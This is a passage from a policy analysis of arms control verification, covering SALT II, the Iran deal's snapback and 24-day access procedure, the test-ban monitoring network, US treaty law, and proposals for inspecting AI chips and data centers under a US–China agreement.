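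Reagan announced on May 27, 1986, that he would no longer base American forces on the SALT II treaty. He cited Soviet violations and the Soviet military buildup, but did not mention Afghanistan, where Soviet troops were still fighting. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* reported that on November 28 the United States deployed its 131st B-52 equipped for cruise missiles, exceeding the treaty's limit of 1,320 launchers and bombers in the category after observing it for seven years. The Soviet reaction was mild. The Los Angeles Times' *SALT Violation Will Hurt Talks, Kremlin Asserts* quoted a spokesman as saying that "nothing fatal" would happen to Soviet security and reported him saying that there was no reason to hurry.

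The limits were easy to keep partly because they were loose. The treaty allowed each side 820 launchers for land-based missiles with multiple warheads. By Reagan's figures, the United States had and planned for only 550 when the treaty was signed, and the Soviet Union had about 600. The number of Soviet missile warheads grew from about 7,000 to more than 9,000 under the treaty's terms.

Observing SALT II also required little from the other government. Each side used its own satellites and sensors to check compliance, so neither had foreign inspectors to expel when relations worsened. SALT II is therefore good evidence that limits can survive a quarrel, but weaker evidence that inspections can. The INF Treaty provides some evidence about inspections. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to them while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan, even though that war had helped to shelve SALT II. By then,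 however, relations had improved in other ways.

### The offer of June 2023

On June 2, 2023, Sullivan offered Russia and China arms control talks "without preconditions". He said that keeping arms control separate from other disputes had been the "bedrock" of nuclear stability for decades. That oversimplifies the history, because Nixon linked the two in what he told Moscow, and Carter did so in his handling of SALT II. With Russia, Sullivan wanted to discuss nuclear risks and what would replace New START after 2026, "rather than waiting to resolve all of our bilateral differences".

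Russia at first seemed willing to consider the U.S. arms control proposal (Bugos, 2023, *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*). A Kremlin spokesman called it "important and positive" and said that Russia expected practical steps to support it, according to the Arms Control Association. Three months later no dialogue had followed, and in January 2024 Lavrov publicly rejected the offer, citing American support for Ukraine.

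Russia may have had a strategic reason to refuse separate arms control talks. Fear of nuclear escalation discouraged NATO governments from entering the war, and talks that calmed this fear would have helped the United States while it continued to arm Ukraine. Even if the Kremlin did not reason this way, keeping arms control separate favors a government that wants to continue the other dispute without raising the risk of nuclear war over one that uses that risk as leverage.

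One government can link arms control to another dispute on its own, but when cooperation requires both sides, both must be willing to keep the issues separate. Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow in 2022 and could not restart them in 2023 without Moscow's agreement. Brezhnev could overlook the mining of North Vietnam's harbors because Nixon still wanted the summit. A government can take some steps without a reply, such as staying below a limit or sending a launch notice, but inspectors can't visit unless the other country receives them.

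### China's suspensions over Taiwan

In August 2022, China canceled three sets of military talks with the United States and suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China was punishing Joe Biden's government for a visit by a legislator he did not control. Xi Jinping agreed to resume the climate talks in November 2022 but did not agree to restore high-level military talks until November 2023. In the meantime, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told Beijing that Washington was "ready to talk when you're ready to talk", according to Breaking Defense's *White House pushes P-5 agreement on missile launch notification* (2023).

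American and Chinese officials also discussed nuclear arms control on November 6, 2023, in their first formal dialogue on the subject in almost five years (The Spokesman-Review, *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*). China rejected another round on July 17, 2024 (Liang, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, 2024). A foreign ministry spokesman said that American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" and that the United States was fully responsible (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). He added that China would still communicate on arms control on the basis of "mutual respect" (Asia News Network, *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US*, 2024).

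This was punishment that might also work as bargaining, since Washington could in principle reduce the sales. Washington did not reduce them, and the State Department called the decision "unfortunate" and said the United States would continue to support Taiwan. Beijing then linked Taiwan arms sales to something Washington valued more, Trump's planned visit to China. In February 2026 it privately warned that a sale worth up to $20 billion could derail the visit, according to a Financial Times report cited by Liang.

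Both suspensions stopped only meetings. The United States and China had no agreed limits on their nuclear forces, no data exchanges about them and no visits to each other's sites, so Beijing lost little by staying away. The United States wanted the talks more because it wanted to learn about China's buildup, while China had long declined to share the size of its arsenal. A government that shuts down a working inspection regime loses more, because it gives up its own access to the rival's sites and gives the rival reason to suspect cheating.

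China also continued some practical cooperation during these disputes. In 2024, the year it halted the nuclear talks, it admitted chemical inspectors and gave Washington notice of a missile test. These examples are encouraging, but they are limited because the inspectors came from an international agency and the notice was a single voluntary message.

A bilateral inspection regime would still depend partly on meetings like the New START session in Cairo that Russia called off. If China suspended such meetings, as it did other talks in 2022 and 2024, because of a quarrel over Taiwan or American export controls on AI chips, disputes about access could go unresolved even while inspectors were still allowed in.

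## Treaty provisions meant to keep verification going

Negotiators write clauses meant to keep governments attending meetings and receiving inspectors. New START's protocol, for example, set a 45-day deadline for convening its commission, but Russia ignored it after calling off the Cairo session in 2022. Some clauses help parties that want to continue settle a disagreement. Others try to discourage a government from leaving by making it wait, explain itself or face a penalty. Many of the cases so far suggest that no clause can stop a government that is determined to leave.

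### Consultative commissions

Consultative commissions are meant to keep a dispute over a seal or a flight route from becoming an accusation of cheating. They differ mainly in how they make decisions. In New START's commission, either of the two members could block any decision. The commissions for the CFE Treaty and Open Skies had about 30 members each but worked by consensus, so any one member could also block a decision.

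These commissions did best on practical questions. Even in October 2020, a month before the United States left Open Skies, the parties agreed to let Russia redirect to Europe the flights it had planned over the United States. They did worst when a technical question depended on a political one. The dispute over Georgia's borders left the Open Skies parties without flight quotas for 2018. Russia stayed in the CFE commission for more than seven years after suspending that treaty but never readmitted inspectors.

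Under the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, a Joint Commission could settle disputes over access with five of its eight votes. Its members were the seven governments in the deal and the European Union. The commission's rules, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), called for it to meet every quarter, within a week if a member asked, and within three days for an access dispute.

### The 24-day limit in the Iran deal

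A host that does not want to refuse inspectors openly can keep discussing their request instead. The Iran deal therefore put a time limit on the discussion. The procedure, in an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, applied to places that Iran had not declared:

1. The IAEA told Iran why it suspected undeclared nuclear work at a site and asked for an explanation. This step had no deadline.
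2. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it requested access in writing and gave its reasons. Iran could propose another way to resolve the concern. The two sides had 14 days from the request to agree.
3. If they failed, the Joint Commission had seven days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by five votes.
4. Iran then had three days to carry it out.

The five-vote rule meant that the United States, the three European governments and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the Europeans had only four votes and would have needed one from Iran, Russia or China. The American withdrawal thus weakened the clause a year before Iran began to drop its own commitments.

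Critics in Washington thought 24 days was too long. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* contrasted the procedure with the "anytime/anywhere" inspections that many had expected. The delay mattered less for work with uranium, which leaves traces that are hard to remove, than for some of the other work the deal banned. For example, the deal banned using computer models to simulate a nuclear explosion, and Iran could have moved a computer in an afternoon. An analysis from INSS, an Israeli research institute, pointed to another limit, that only the IAEA could start the procedure.

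The 24 days did not end in a penalty either. If Iran had ignored the commission, a complaint could have taken up to 35 days in the deal's general dispute procedure and another 30 in the Security Council. Without agreed extensions, the whole process could have taken about 89 days from the request for access (24 + 35 + 30).

The IAEA does not appear to have taken any request through all these steps. The deadlines lost their effect when Iran stopped carrying out the deal in February 2021. They would have helped little after the 2025 bombing anyway, because most of the sites Iran then closed to inspectors were ones it had declared.

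### Notice periods, fixed terms and the protection of satellites

Withdrawal clauses are meant to prevent a government from leaving in anger and to give the others time to respond to its complaint. Notice periods ranged from three months under New START to six under Open Skies. New START and the CFE Treaty also required a withdrawing government to state the extraordinary events behind its decision.

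No government that gave notice of withdrawal from the CFE Treaty or Open Skies changed its mind before the notice period ended. Withdrawing states must state their reasons, but this does not prevent them from leaving because each state judges its own supreme interests. The notice period still gave the remaining parties useful time to rearrange flights or prepare a joint response.

A fixed term makes a treaty easier for a government to sign, because it is not committing itself forever. But the treaty then ends on a set date unless rivals agree to renew it. New START's one extension only moved that date from 2021 to 2026.

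Long terms did no better at keeping inspections going. The Iran deal was to give inspectors daily access to the Natanz enrichment site for 15 years and let them monitor centrifuge parts for 20 and uranium ore concentrate for 25. Most of these periods began in January 2016, so inspectors should have been following Iran's ore concentrate until 2041, but they lost track of it after five years.

The promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites has a better record, since American satellites kept supplying useful evidence about Russian forces after Russia suspended New START in 2023. The clause may deserve little of the credit, because each side could have retaliated against the other's satellites and had reason to fear a rival that could no longer monitor the other side's forces. The treaty formalized a restraint that both sides already wanted, which may be why the restraint lasted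 as long as the treaty did.

### How snapback worked

The Security Council agreed in 2015 to lift its sanctions on Iran once Iran had taken the required steps. Western governments needed a way to restore the sanctions later without Russia or China vetoing the attempt. The solution, known as snapback, was to have the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, rather than on whether to restore them.

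Any state in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the UN Security Council that another was in "significant non-performance" of its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, six earlier sanctions resolutions returned automatically. If no member proposed a draft within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. A veto could therefore restore the sanctions but not block their return. A permanent member could even introduce the resolution and then veto it, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains.

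Snapback gave Iran no comparable remedy. If Iran had complained to the Council about the United States, it would have risked restoring sanctions against itself. Its practical remedy was a different clause, which let a participant with an unresolved complaint stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part". Iran had also stated in the text that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to do this. So the designers had protected the sanctions from a Russian or Chinese veto, but restricting monitoring remained Iran's main way to retaliate, and it did so after the United States left the agreement.

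The United States tried to trigger snapback itself in 2020 but failed. It argued that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving a non-binding political deal did not remove its right to use snapback, according to a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020).

### The European notification of 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on August 28, 2025. They had little time left, because the resolution and its snapback provision were due to end on October 18, ten years after the deal's formal adoption. Security Council Report (2025), a research group that follows the Council, adds that the Europeans wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October.

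On September 19 the Council voted on a draft to keep the sanctions relief. The draft needed nine votes but got only four, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan, while nine members voted against it and two abstained (Mishra, 2025). It would therefore have failed even without a veto. Another attempt a week later also failed, and the sanctions returned at the end of September 27, Greenwich time.

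Russia, China and Iran said that none of this had legal effect. Their objections, collected in the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), came down to two:

- The Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal and so had no standing to accuse Iran.
- They had not completed the deal's dispute procedure. Russia said that the Joint Commission had never decided to activate it, and Iran said that the participants had neither all recognized it nor exhausted it.

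The Europeans replied that they had activated the procedure in January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had confirmed this the same day.

Russia's procedural objection is weak, because the deal let any participant refer a complaint without the commission's consent. Iran's is somewhat stronger, because the Europeans had begun the dispute procedure more than five years before they notified the Council, and the deal expected a complaining state to describe its good-faith efforts to finish that procedure. The objection about standing rests on a general principle that a party cannot profit from its own breach. Nothing in the snapback paragraphs makes the right to use snapback depend on the complaining state's own record, though the United States had given Iran the much larger grievance.

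The two sides also disagreed about whether the resolution still existed, because its text canceled the October end date if the old sanctions had already returned. In *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, the ambassadors of China, Iran and Russia (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025) declared that every provision had ended that day and that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue. The Europeans held that the sanctions were in force and the Council's work continued. Snapback had removed the veto over the return of sanctions, but it provided no way to decide whether they had returned.

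### Whether snapback protected monitoring

The main loss of access in Iran came before snapback, so snapback did not cause it. The deal's extra monitoring had stopped in 2021, and Iran's law suspending cooperation with the IAEA came nearly two months before the European notification that triggered snapback.

The threat of returning sanctions may have helped for a few weeks. Iran signed the Cairo arrangement on inspections on September 9, twelve days after the notification, when it could still hope to stop the sanctions. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) warned later that month that the approaching return of sanctions was already endangering the arrangement.

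Once the sanctions had returned, Iran had less to gain by cooperating. It said it would suspend its arrangement with the IAEA, although President Pezeshkian promised Iran would stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. On October 5, Foreign Minister Araghchi called the arrangement "no longer relevant" (L'Orient Today's *Iran says cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog no longer relevant* (2025)), but inspectors continued to visit undamaged sites that autumn. When Iran formally ended the arrangement in November, Araghchi blamed an IAEA board resolution rather than the sanctions, the Arms Control Association reported.

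Iran, Russia and China then wrote to IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi that his mandate to report on monitoring under the resolution had ended on October 18, according to Iran International, a Persian-language news outlet based abroad. The board made a new request for reports in November, and the IAEA has relied on it since. This was a useful safeguard because Russia and China have votes on the board but no veto.

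Enforcing the restored sanctions was much harder than restoring them. A Council committee, helped by a panel of experts, oversees the sanctions, but the reversed vote protected neither the committee's chair nor the panel's mandate. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reported in September 2026 that the committee had not met in the year since the Council re-established it. Russia and China had also rejected eight proposed experts, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). On September 17 they vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 members supported it. Russia and China could not stop the Council from discussing Iran, because members cannot veto procedural votes. They had lost such a vote by 11 to 2 in March, according to the United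 Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

Snapback restored the sanctions on the night of September 27, as its drafters intended, but did little afterward. The governments that restored the sanctions maintain that they still bind UN members, and can enforce them at home. Inspectors gained no access from the sanctions' return, and the Europeans had used up their strongest threat.

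### The network that monitors nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, yet much of its verification system operates every day. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. Russia became one of the nine when it revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the United States, which has signed but never ratified.

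The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations use four methods:

- 170 seismic stations record shock waves in the ground.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for sound waves in the oceans.
- 60 infrasound stations pick up very low sounds in the air.
- 80 radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles, and some also detect gases.

By June 30, 2025, 301 of the stations were in place and 292 were certified, according to CTBTO (2025), the organization that runs the network. Counting laboratories, 307 of the 337 facilities were certified that November (Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*). The total had reached 300 in 2019, so the network has gained only seven certified facilities in about six years. The sites remaining in 2019 posed the hardest logistical and political problems, according to *CTBT International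 Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*.

The network keeps supplying data partly because the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to build and run it provisionally. The commission's work therefore never depended on the treaty's entry into force. When Russia revoked its ratification, it remained a signatory, and no budget, office or station lost its legal basis.

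Host countries also benefit because the same instruments record earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, and a government that sends data from its own stations can use data from everyone else's. Sharing the data gives away few secrets, since a seismograph in Norway reveals little about Norway's armed forces, and instruments abroad would detect any nuclear explosion there anyway. The possible loss L in the earlier inequality, B > p × L, is therefore small, as it was for visits to ordinary chemical plants.

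The network can also work without the cooperation of the country it monitors. North Korea has not signed the treaty, but the stations detected all six of its declared nuclear tests, according to the CTBTO. If a host country switches off a station, other stations cover part of the gap.

Hosts sometimes leave such gaps. In August 2019, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data after a deadly explosion at a missile test range in northern Russia. The gap was more serious than the loss of a few seismographs would have been, because radioactive particles are harder to study from far away than shock waves. The stations later resumed sending data. The episode shows that a government can withhold a particular measurement while staying in the system.

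On-site inspections, the treaty's most intrusive measure, have not faced any political test. NTI's *Nuclear Testing* notes that they will not exist until the treaty takes effect. CTBTO has only rehearsed them, with an exercise in Hungary in 2024 and a larger one planned for Namibia in 2026. The Russian and American governments might be less relaxed about the arrangement if inspectors had the right to visit their test sites. For now, the more immediate worry is maintaining the network, and CTBTO described its long-term upkeep as a central focus of its work in 2025.

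### Whether a clause can hold a government that wants to leave

A treaty clause is judged more fairly by whether it affected when a government left, what consequences that government faced, or what the other parties lost. The claim that no clause can stop a determined government is partly true by definition, because people usually call a government determined after it has left.

Notice periods affected only when states left. Snapback threatened Iran with further penalties, but it already faced American sanctions and had already been bombed, so the threat was not enough to make it open the damaged sites. Only the Cairo arrangement, which Iran signed while snapback was still pending, suggests that a penalty can influence a wavering government. This is weak evidence, because Iran also had other reasons to negotiate that month.

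Voting rules had a narrower effect. The reversed vote stopped Russia and China from protecting Iran in the Council, and the five-vote rule might have stopped them from doing so in the Joint Commission. But these rules constrain third parties. Inspections still require the host to let inspectors in, and none of these treaties provided a substitute for its consent.

The claim therefore holds for inspections on a state's own territory, but not for verification as a whole. The test-ban network and the nuclear powers' satellites kept working after governments revoked or suspended their commitments, because most of the instruments were in other countries or in space. Negotiators probably have more success limiting what a departing government can switch off than persuading it to stay.

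| Clause | Purpose | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-member commission | Settle disputes | New START, 2022 | Russia called off the session and refused another |
| Commission working by consensus | Settle disputes | Open Skies, 2018 and 2020 | No agreement on quotas for 2018; agreement on moving Russian flights in 2020 |
| 24-day limit on access disputes | Settle disputes | Iran deal | Apparently never used in full; no effect after February 2021 |
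| Ban on interfering with satellites | Protect remote monitoring | New START, 2023–2026 | Satellite monitoring continued; the promise ended with the treaty |
| Withdrawal notice | Delay departure | CFE Treaty, 2023; Open Skies, 2020 and 2021 | All three departures went ahead on schedule |
| Fixed term with one extension | Allow review and renewal | New START | Extended in 2021; expired in 2026 |
| Monitoring periods of 15 to 25 years | Commit the host for longer | Iran deal | Iran stopped the extra monitoring after five years |
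| Snapback of sanctions | Penalize a breach | Iran, 2025 | Sanctions returned, but inspectors gained no access and the UN committee could not work |
| Provisional operation before entry into force | Keep monitoring independent of ratification | Test-ban network | Over 90 percent of facilities running after Russia revoked its ratification |

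## Executive agreements and ratified treaties

The agreements whose clauses failed to hold governments differed in legal status. The US Senate had approved New START by a two-thirds vote, while the Iran deal was a political commitment with no legal force. If a ratified treaty is harder to abandon, an AI agreement should take that form. But governments may choose treaties for agreements that already have wide support, in which case the legal form itself would do little to make them last.

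### Four forms of commitment

American practice distinguishes four main forms:

| Form | Who approves it | Legally binding | Arms control example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators voting | Yes | New START |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and a majority in both houses, before or after the talks | Yes | The 1972 freeze on offensive missiles |
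| Sole executive agreement | The president, under the office's constitutional powers | Yes | The 1988 agreement on launch notices |
| Political commitment | The president | No | The Iran nuclear deal |

Treaties have made up less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the World War II era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). International law treats treaties and binding executive agreements alike, so Senate approval would not give China a stronger legal claim against the United States. The differences are domestic, and the State Department has a lot of discretion to choose between a treaty and an executive agreement.

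Arms control is a partial exception, because a US statute bars the president from binding the country to militarily significant limits on its forces or weapons without a treaty or an act of Congress. That rule might cover a cap on military computing, but it probably wouldn't cover a promise to count the chips in commercial data centers.

Political commitments, such as the statements that American and Chinese leaders made on AI in 2026, are the easiest to make. Presidents claim the power to make them without Congress, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether they have it.

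In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, these include political treaties and agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many others. The law requires the same procedure for leaving an agreement as for making it, so the Standing Committee would also have to approve withdrawal from any agreement it had ratified.

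On paper this rule is tighter than the American one, because the US Constitution does not say who may end a treaty. In practice the Communist Party's leaders decide, and the Standing Committee is very unlikely to overrule them. They can also stop attending meetings without any legal procedure, as they did over Taiwan in 2024.

### Nyarko's comparison

Since executive agreements are much easier to conclude, legal scholars have wondered why presidents still use treaties. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, compared the puzzle to a company selling a kitchen knife for $2,000 when it mass-produces something similar for $100. Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, proposed that treaties last longer than executive agreements.

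Nyarko followed 7,966 agreements listed between 1982 and 2012 in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's register. He counted an agreement as ended if it appeared in one edition but not the next. About 5 percent were treaties, and 20 percent of all the agreements ended during the period.

He then used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients live. In simplified form, his main model was:

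h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βT + controls)

Here h(t) is the risk that an agreement still in force ends in year t, and h₀(t) is the baseline risk for that year. T is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement. If β is negative, treaty form cuts the risk by the same proportion every year. The controls included the subject of the agreement, the partner country, the signing president and the balance of parties in the Senate.

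Nyarko found that treaties lasted significantly longer even with these controls. His totals imply that a little over 1 percent of agreements ended in a typical year. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose executive agreements had a 1.2 percent risk of ending each year and treaties had half that risk (β of about −0.69). Over 20 years, about 21 percent of the executive agreements would end, compared with 11 percent of the treaties.

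Nyarko attributes the difference to the political effort a treaty requires. A president has to use time and favors to win two thirds of the Senate, so one who is not serious about a promise will choose an easier form of agreement. Other governments can therefore read the choice of a treaty as a sign of commitment, much as Kydd's costly signals reveal intentions.

Selection could explain part of the same result. Presidents submit agreements to the Senate when they expect to win, and an agreement that both parties support is likely to survive a change of president whether it is a treaty or an executive agreement. Nyarko's controls measure how hard it generally was for a president to get legislation through the Senate, but not how much support each agreement had. Treaties and executive agreements also tend to cover different subjects. Treaties made up 94 percent of extradition agreements, which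 governments expect to use for decades, whereas many executive agreements cover a single project. Controlling for broad subject categories removes only some of this difference.

Another difficulty is that Nyarko used length of life as a proxy for durability, as Koremenos (2019) noted in a response. An agreement that expires on schedule therefore counts as ended, just like one that a government abandons. START I, for example, ran its full 15-year term but appears in the data as ended.

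The register is even less informative about verification. By this measure New START would have survived until February 2026, almost six years after its last inspection. Nyarko's finding is good evidence that treaties stay listed as in force longer, but it is little evidence of whether inspectors can still get in.

### The Iran deal and three ratified treaties

The Iran deal fits Nyarko's finding. In May 2015, Congress passed a law that required President Obama to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran, legally binding or not, for congressional review. During the review, he could not lift the sanctions Congress had imposed. In September, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution of disapproval, two fewer than they needed, and the deal went ahead although neither house had approved it.

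Leaving the Iran nuclear deal was legally simple for the United States. The deal had no withdrawal clause or notice period, and Congress had not repealed the American sanctions laws. President Obama had suspended the sanctions with waivers that a president had to renew regularly. The United States had carried out its side of the deal for a little over two years when President Trump left it in 2018. He only had to stop renewing the waivers and order the sanctions restored, which did not require a vote in Congress.

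Ratified treaties lasted longer, but presidents left them too:

- The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defenses from 1972. President George W. Bush, who wanted to build such defenses, gave six months' notice in December 2001.
- The INF Treaty took effect in 1988. The Trump administration gave notice in February 2019, citing a Russian missile that violated it, and left that August.
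- The Open Skies Treaty took effect in 2002, and the United States left in November 2020.

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5. Such majorities may have protected the treaties for a time, since each survived several changes of president. But they did not bind later presidents with different aims, who could use the treaties' withdrawal clauses without returning to the Senate.

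Only one of these exits stopped any inspections. Each side verified the ABM Treaty with its own satellites, and the INF Treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001. The long life of these two treaties is therefore poor evidence that ratification protects inspectors' access.

Some legally weaker agreements also did well, including the unratified SALT II and the 1988 agreement on launch notices, which never went to the Senate. Both required little of the parties, so an agreement's demands on a government seem to matter more than its legal form.

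### The notice that Congress required

In 2019, some members of Congress expected Trump to leave the Open Skies Treaty and tried to delay him. The annual defense act required the secretaries of state and defense to notify four congressional committees at least 120 days before the United States gave notice to the other parties. The secretaries had to confirm that withdrawal served national security interests and that they had consulted the other parties. Trump signed the act in December 2019 but said he would follow this provision only as far as his constitutional powers allowed.

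On May 22, 2020, the two secretaries sent Congress both confirmations and told it that Trump would not wait 120 days. The Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch had already cleared this step, and they set out their reasons that September in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). Their argument had three steps:

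1. The Constitution makes the president responsible for carrying out treaties and for speaking to other governments.
2. Using a treaty's withdrawal clause is part of both tasks.
3. Congress therefore cannot make the president wait before using it.

Long practice supports the first two steps, but the third was new. In the nineteenth century, Congress and the president usually ended treaties together, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). Presidents began ending them alone in 1899, and this became normal during the twentieth century. But the executive branch does not appear to have claimed before 2020 that Congress had no power to restrict presidents from doing so. A president who can act when Congress is silent may still lack the power to act against a statute. The opinion does not bind Congress or the courts, although the executive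 branch has traditionally treated such opinions as binding on itself.

Waiting the 120 days could have changed the outcome. Counted from May 22, they would have ended on September 19, and the treaty's own six-month notice would have run until March 2021. Joe Biden became president that January and could probably have canceled the notice before it took effect, without asking the Senate. He might still have let the withdrawal go ahead, given his administration's later complaints about Russia. Rejoining after the United States had left was much harder. Rademaker (2021) reviewed several theories for rejoining without a new Senate vote and judged some legally unsupportable and the rest impractical.

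Congress went further in 2023, when it barred the president from suspending or leaving the NATO treaty without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. This appears to be the first law of its kind, and no court has tested it. Judges have dismissed past lawsuits over treaty exits, either because they considered the matter political or because the members of Congress who sued could not show a personal injury. A court might be more willing to rule on the constitutional question now that there is a clear statutory ban, but a plaintiff would still need standing.

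Approval by both houses does not by itself prevent a president from withdrawing either. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement without limiting the president's power to leave it, and a 2018 Justice Department opinion concluded that he could withdraw without new legislation, as Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President’s Obligations Related to NAFTA* recounts. A law approving an AI agreement would have to restrict withdrawal expressly, and a president might still refuse to obey it.

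### Foreign inspectors in private data centers

New START inspectors visited military bases, where the president could order officers to admit them. But private companies own most large American data centers, and a US promise to China would not by itself give inspectors the right to enter them.

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled that federal safety inspectors generally needed a warrant to enter a workplace if the owner objected. The Court has made exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing, but these may not cover data centers. Judges need a law that specifies who may inspect, what they may examine and how officials choose a site before they can issue inspection warrants. An executive agreement that rests only on the president's authority is unlikely to meet that need.

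A ratified treaty might not be enough either. Many treaty provisions are not "self-executing", meaning American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law to carry them out (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). If an inspection provision were one of these, the United States would owe China the inspection under international law, but a company that refused to admit inspectors would break no American law. Negotiators could try to draft a provision that courts would enforce directly, but it would still rank below the Constitution, and it could not fund inspectors, because only Congress can appropriate money.

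Earlier inspection agreements needed such laws. The 1998 law on chemical inspections came a year after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and inspections of the American chemical industry began only in 2000. The United States signed its Additional Protocol with the IAEA in 1998. The Senate approved it in 2004, Congress passed the law to carry it out in 2006, and the protocol took effect in 2009. Both laws provide for warrants.

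A president could avoid some of the delay by starting with government computers and with companies that consent. The government could also make access a condition of a contract or a lease of federal land. Export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, but the Commerce Department could license inspectors' visits. Relying on consent would make inspections less durable, however, because a company could stop them even if both governments wanted them to continue.

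China's leaders could probably open a private data center to inspectors faster than American officials could, and close it again just as fast. This difference could cause a dispute. If an American judge refused or delayed a warrant, Chinese officials might take it for deliberate obstruction, as American officials did with Iraq's refusals in the 1990s. An agreement could reduce this risk by allowing time for a warrant and naming the law that governs it.

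### Choosing a form for an AI agreement

A treaty would show the broadest American support, but 34 senators could block it. The Senate approved 19 treaties during Obama's eight years, while his administration concluded 524 executive agreements in its first term alone, by Nyarko's count. New START took more than eight months from signature to the Senate's vote, although its inspections were of a familiar kind. An AI agreement would be less familiar, and the chips and training methods it covered could change while senators debated it.

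An executive agreement could start within weeks, and a later president could drop it just as quickly. It would also be easier to rejoin than a treaty. Biden was able to bring the United States back into the Paris climate agreement within a month of taking office because no president had submitted it to the Senate. Trump later withdrew the country again. Such reversals would harm an inspection regime more than a climate agreement, because inspectors would lose continuity of knowledge about the chips.

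The most practical combination is probably an executive agreement backed by a statute. Congress could pass the statute by ordinary majorities, though most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. The statute could fund inspectors for several years, authorize warrants, protect trade secrets and require notice before a president suspended or left the agreement. If a president left the agreement anyway, the inspection powers could remain in law for a successor to use.

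This would still take time, and Congress might attach exceptions that weaken access, as it did with the national security exception for chemical inspections. The two governments could begin with declarations and visits to government sites while Congress worked on the rest. But they should not promise access to private data centers before American officials have the legal power to provide it, because the United States could then be in breach as soon as Chinese inspectors arrived.

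## What verification of AI computing would ask of rivals

Before American or Chinese officials open a data center to foreign inspectors, they have to decide what the inspectors may learn there. Inspectors can count chips by walking through the building with a list. But to verify what the chips are doing, they need some record of the chips' activity, which may contain the owner's most valuable secrets.

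Proposals for AI agreements usually include both on-site inspectors and a register of where chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals, of which seven include inspectors and seven include a register. It sorted the proposed measures into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and making sure that monitored chips do only permitted work.

### Following chips from the factory

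A chip registry would resemble the New START database, which gave every weapon its own identifier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out how one could work:

1. Monitors follow the production of processors and memory, and then the testing, packaging and assembly of finished AI chips.
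2. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government registers every large cluster of chips, with their location, type, quantity and serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
3. Governments give 14 days' notice before any chips move, and inspectors may watch the transfer.
4. A broken chip counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body certifies its destruction.

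The draft measures clusters in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to go on the register.

A complete registry would show how many chips each side has and where they should be. The technical body would hold this data and pass all of it to the United States and China. Each government could then use the other's data to help choose targets for sabotage or attack.

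New chips are easier to monitor because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. But China is building its own supply chain, so Chinese factories would have to admit monitors too. Taiwan would also need a separate arrangement. MIRI suggests copying the one that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

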